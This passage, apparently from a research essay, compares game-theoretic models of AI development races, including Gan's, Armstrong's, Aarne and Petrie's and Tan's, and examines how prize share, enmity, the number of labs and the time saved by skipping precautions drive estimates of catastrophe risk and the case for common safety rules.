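The last column matters to any lab considering slowing down first. When a lab slows, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, but each month of speed also improves their chances by more. The first effect is stronger when the prize is large compared with the base stake. With three labs, the two effects cancel at a prize share of exactly 0.5, the value Gan assumes, so whether rivals would follow a lab that slowed slightly depends on whether the true π is just above or just below 0.5.

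We can rule out some pairs, such as π = 0.25 and κ = 0.15. The racing condition still holds there, but Gan's formulas imply that a lab would do about 4% better if it nearly stopped its research and settled for its base stake. A race this fast therefore requires a prize share somewhat above 0.25.

### How much risk racing adds

| Setting | Research share | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
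|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with the prize awarded at random | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays the finish by a year at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 6% figure is for a rule that almost stops capability research for years. If the rule could delay the finish by only a year, the risk would still be 47%. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing, so by month 69 each lab would have about 360 times as much as at the end of an 18-month race. A lab that broke the rule could then advance very quickly.

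A lab can't reduce the risk much by acting alone. If a single lab adopted the 0.06% research share, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction from a common rule.

Labs race faster than a common rule would allow partly because they are competing for the prize, and partly because each counts only its own loss in a catastrophe. Gan measures how much the competition contributes by removing the two causes one at a time, in both orders. Removing the competition first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count everyone's losses from its own research, the risk falls to 33%. Removing the competition after that lowers it to 6%, which closes 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

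The order matters because each cause makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will give up three times as much safety for the same improvement in its chances of winning. Quoting 91% alone as the contest's share of the problem is therefore misleading.

The answer also depends on the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the contest's share falls to 69% if Gan removes the contest first, 20% if second, and 44% on average. If full-speed risk is 75%, awarding the prize at random leaves a 12% risk, while making labs count their rivals' losses leaves 33%. If full-speed risk is 25%, the two policies leave about 10% and 8%. A government that could address only one cause should therefore address the contest if full-speed risk is 75% and, by a small margin, the uncounted losses if it is 25%.

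### Where the calibration breaks down

Changing one input at a time gives the following risks. In the rows with a different takeoff length or full-speed risk, other parts of the takeoff model are also adjusted to fit.

| Change to the inputs | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Prize share halved, same κ | 49% | 6% |
| Contest sensitivity doubled | 81% | 6% |
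| Two labs | 53% | 6% |
| Four labs | 81% | 6% |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 89% | 7% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% | 4% |
| Nine-month takeoff, same κ | 77% | 10% |
| 36-month takeoff, same κ | 66% | 4% |
| Full-speed risk of 25%, κ refitted | 25% | 4% |

The risk from racing varies greatly, but a common rule is much safer in every row. This agreement depends on the assumption that labs learn enough about safety while they wait. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, delay would only expose labs to danger for longer. V would then be negative, and labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

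The prize share was about 12% in the biologists' races that Hill and Stein studied, while the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic were consistent with shares from 61% to 82%. With κ fixed at 0.075, the 12% share gives a racing risk of about a third, and the higher shares give about 80%.

No positive value of κ fits if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. At 10%, V is only 0.0063 at the assumed research share, less than the 0.0075 that a lab demands even without a prize, so labs would research faster than Gan assumes. Researchers' median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%, slightly below the limit. But that survey asked about AI in general, and the risk should be higher if labs go through a takeoff at full speed.

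The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same risk in fewer months, so finishing sooner avoids more danger. The table still has a result for nine months because Gan keeps κ at 0.075 in that case and lets the labs choose their speed. The labs then put as much computing power into research as the model allows.

### Other models with assumed numbers

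Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on chips that could prove how their owners use them, ask whether two states would keep an agreement to limit AI development. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth W, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to cheat would win, cheating doesn't pay when:

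W(1 − d)p < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that W is at most 1.5 and d at least 0.1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has a better than 74% chance of winning. Their figure for d is based on the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which they raise because a race without an agreement should be more dangerous. Their figure for W is a judgment, and they say it could be from 2 to 10 for a state that values extra territory and resources as much as what it already has. Even if fast detection left the cheater with no advantage (p = 0.5), the agreement would fail once W exceeded 2.2.

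Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that the agreement holds regardless of p if d is above 1 − 1/W, not 1/W as they state. At W = 1.5, the threshold is 33% rather than 67%.

They acknowledge that states would probably rather be defeated by people than destroyed by AI. Allowing for this makes the agreement weaker. If losing is worth half as much as winning (an enmity of 0.5), cheating is worthwhile once the cheater has a 48% chance of winning. Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model, but here it encourages cheating, because a cheater who loses the race is less badly off. The effect also depends on why enmity is lower. If the winner has to give a fifth of its gains to the loser, cheating becomes less rewarding too, and the cheater needs a 90% chance of winning.

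*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two states that each decide when to deploy AGI, and uses formulas instead of estimated values. Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, has an 80% chance of success, and costs each state another $10 trillion if it fails. If the winner takes everything, a state gains by deploying before its rival once AGI is worth $1.25 trillion, but it doesn't expect to come out ahead overall until AGI is worth $3.75 trillion. Between those values, in the "suicide region", each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose money.

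In this example, the region disappears if the second state gets at least 40% of AGI's value. The losing papers in biologists' races got about 44% of the citations, so an AGI race that split the value the same way wouldn't have this problem. Tan instead assumes the second state gets almost nothing.

The size of a shared catastrophe affects a state's decision unless the state considers its rival as safe as itself. A state that gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 70% would rush to deploy even a worthless AGI, just to stop its rival from going first. If it gave its rival 90%, it would wait unless AGI were worth at least $2.5 trillion. The gap between the two safety estimates therefore matters more here than how bad either state thinks a catastrophe would be.

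*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds economic growth to the Armstrong model and bases some of its inputs on data. Japan's income per person was about 77% of America's in 1980, so Currie guesses that the loser of an AI race would have 20% to 30% less to consume than the winner. The comparison is weak evidence of how much losing reduces consumption, because Japan was already poorer than the United States before the Second World War.

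Currie's range for the loser's penalty is also too wide to give a precise chance of survival. In one example, the leader has half the advantage it would need to race at the ideal speed, and the loser gets 30% less. The chance of survival is 25%, compared with 67% at the ideal speed (the draft misprints these as 0.25% and 0.67%). Changing the penalty from 30% to 20%, still within the range, raises the chance of survival to 52%. A second model in the thesis uses the American advantage in computing power over China to set the capability gap. This advantage is easier to measure, but the model still relies on assumed values for the enmity and the risk.

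Models of a race between the United States and China also need an assumption about what China would do if the United States held back. Suppose American enmity is 0.3 and the United States has a 50% chance of winning if it races. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if it races and wins, 20% if it races and China wins, and 15% if it holds back and China wins. If holding back guaranteed a Chinese win, racing would be worth 0.73 to the United States and holding back 0.60. But if China slowed down too, the United States might keep its 50% chance and the risk might fall to 5% whoever won. Holding back would then be worth 0.81, so whether racing looks better depends largely on how the analyst assumes China would respond.

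### Ranges in the Armstrong model

The Armstrong model needs fewer numbers. If four teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(4e), or zero if that is negative:

| Capability range µ | e = 0.1 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 86% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 72% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The evidence on enmity rules out little of this table. Citations in biology imply an enmity of 0.21, and the prizes and base stakes that fit OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations imply 0.86 to 0.95, before counting any hostility or fear of a rival's intentions.

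The capability range, µ, is even less certain, because it depends on how much time a team saves by dropping every precaution. Suppose six months separate the strongest developer from the weakest. If dropping every precaution saves a year, µ is 6/12, or 0.5. If it saves six months, which is how long testers had with GPT-4, µ is 1. If it saves only the 16 days that a lab in Gan's model gains by moving its safety computing into research, µ is about 11, and the model predicts no risk at any enmity up to 1.

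The effect of information also depends on these values. Averaging over all possible draws of capability for four teams gives:

| Values | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.25 | 50% | 77% | 61% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.9 | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

Developers already know something about their own capabilities, so the practical question is whether they should also learn about each other's. Sharing this information lowers the risk by 16 points in the first row, barely changes it in the second, and raises it by three points in the third.

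### Which conclusions survive

Reducing what a winner gains at its rivals' expense lowers the risk, or at least doesn't raise it, across these ranges. A smaller prize share slows labs in Gan's model, a transfer from winner to loser makes cheating less attractive in Aarne and Petrie's, and a larger share for the second state makes early deployment less attractive in Tan's. How much the risk falls is much less certain. In the Armstrong model, halving enmity from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the risk from 86% to 72% if µ is 0.5, and from 44% to zero if µ is 2.

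Having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk, but not always. If each team in the Armstrong model knows only its own capability, µ is 1 and enmity is 0.1, adding a third team to a race between two lowers the risk from 39% to 38%. The extra team makes everyone hurry a little more, but the best of three teams is also more capable, on average, than the best of two. In Gan's model, the risk rises with each additional lab, though each lab may do less research if every lab adds a fixed amount of danger.

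The case for regulation can reverse depending on which available estimate of the speed gained by ignoring safety is used. Suppose ignoring safety carries a 10% risk. In Han and colleagues' model, everyone does better if all develop safely only when the risk is above a threshold, which rises with the speed gain. If the gain comes from cutting six months of testing to a week, the threshold is about a third, so everyone does better without precautions. With the 3% gain estimated from Gan's computing shares, the threshold is only 3%. Everyone would then do better if all developed safely, but competition would prevent it.

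The time a developer saves by dropping precautions is the parameter most worth measuring next. In the no-information Armstrong model, the chance of disaster depends on µ/(en), so it is most useful to narrow down the quantity whose highest and lowest plausible values differ by the largest factor. The number of serious competitors, n, might be anywhere from three to six, a factor of two. Enmity, e, might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95, a factor of about five. The capability range, µ, runs from 0.5 to 11 in the examples above, a factor of more than 20, entirely because the time saved is uncertain.

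Gan's model also requires an estimate of how much risk a month of delay removes. Developers know the most about how long precautions take, and they could record how many days each one delays a model, excluding work done in parallel. Even a rough estimate would help. In the example with six months between the strongest and weakest developers, it would show whether µ is closer to 1 or 11.
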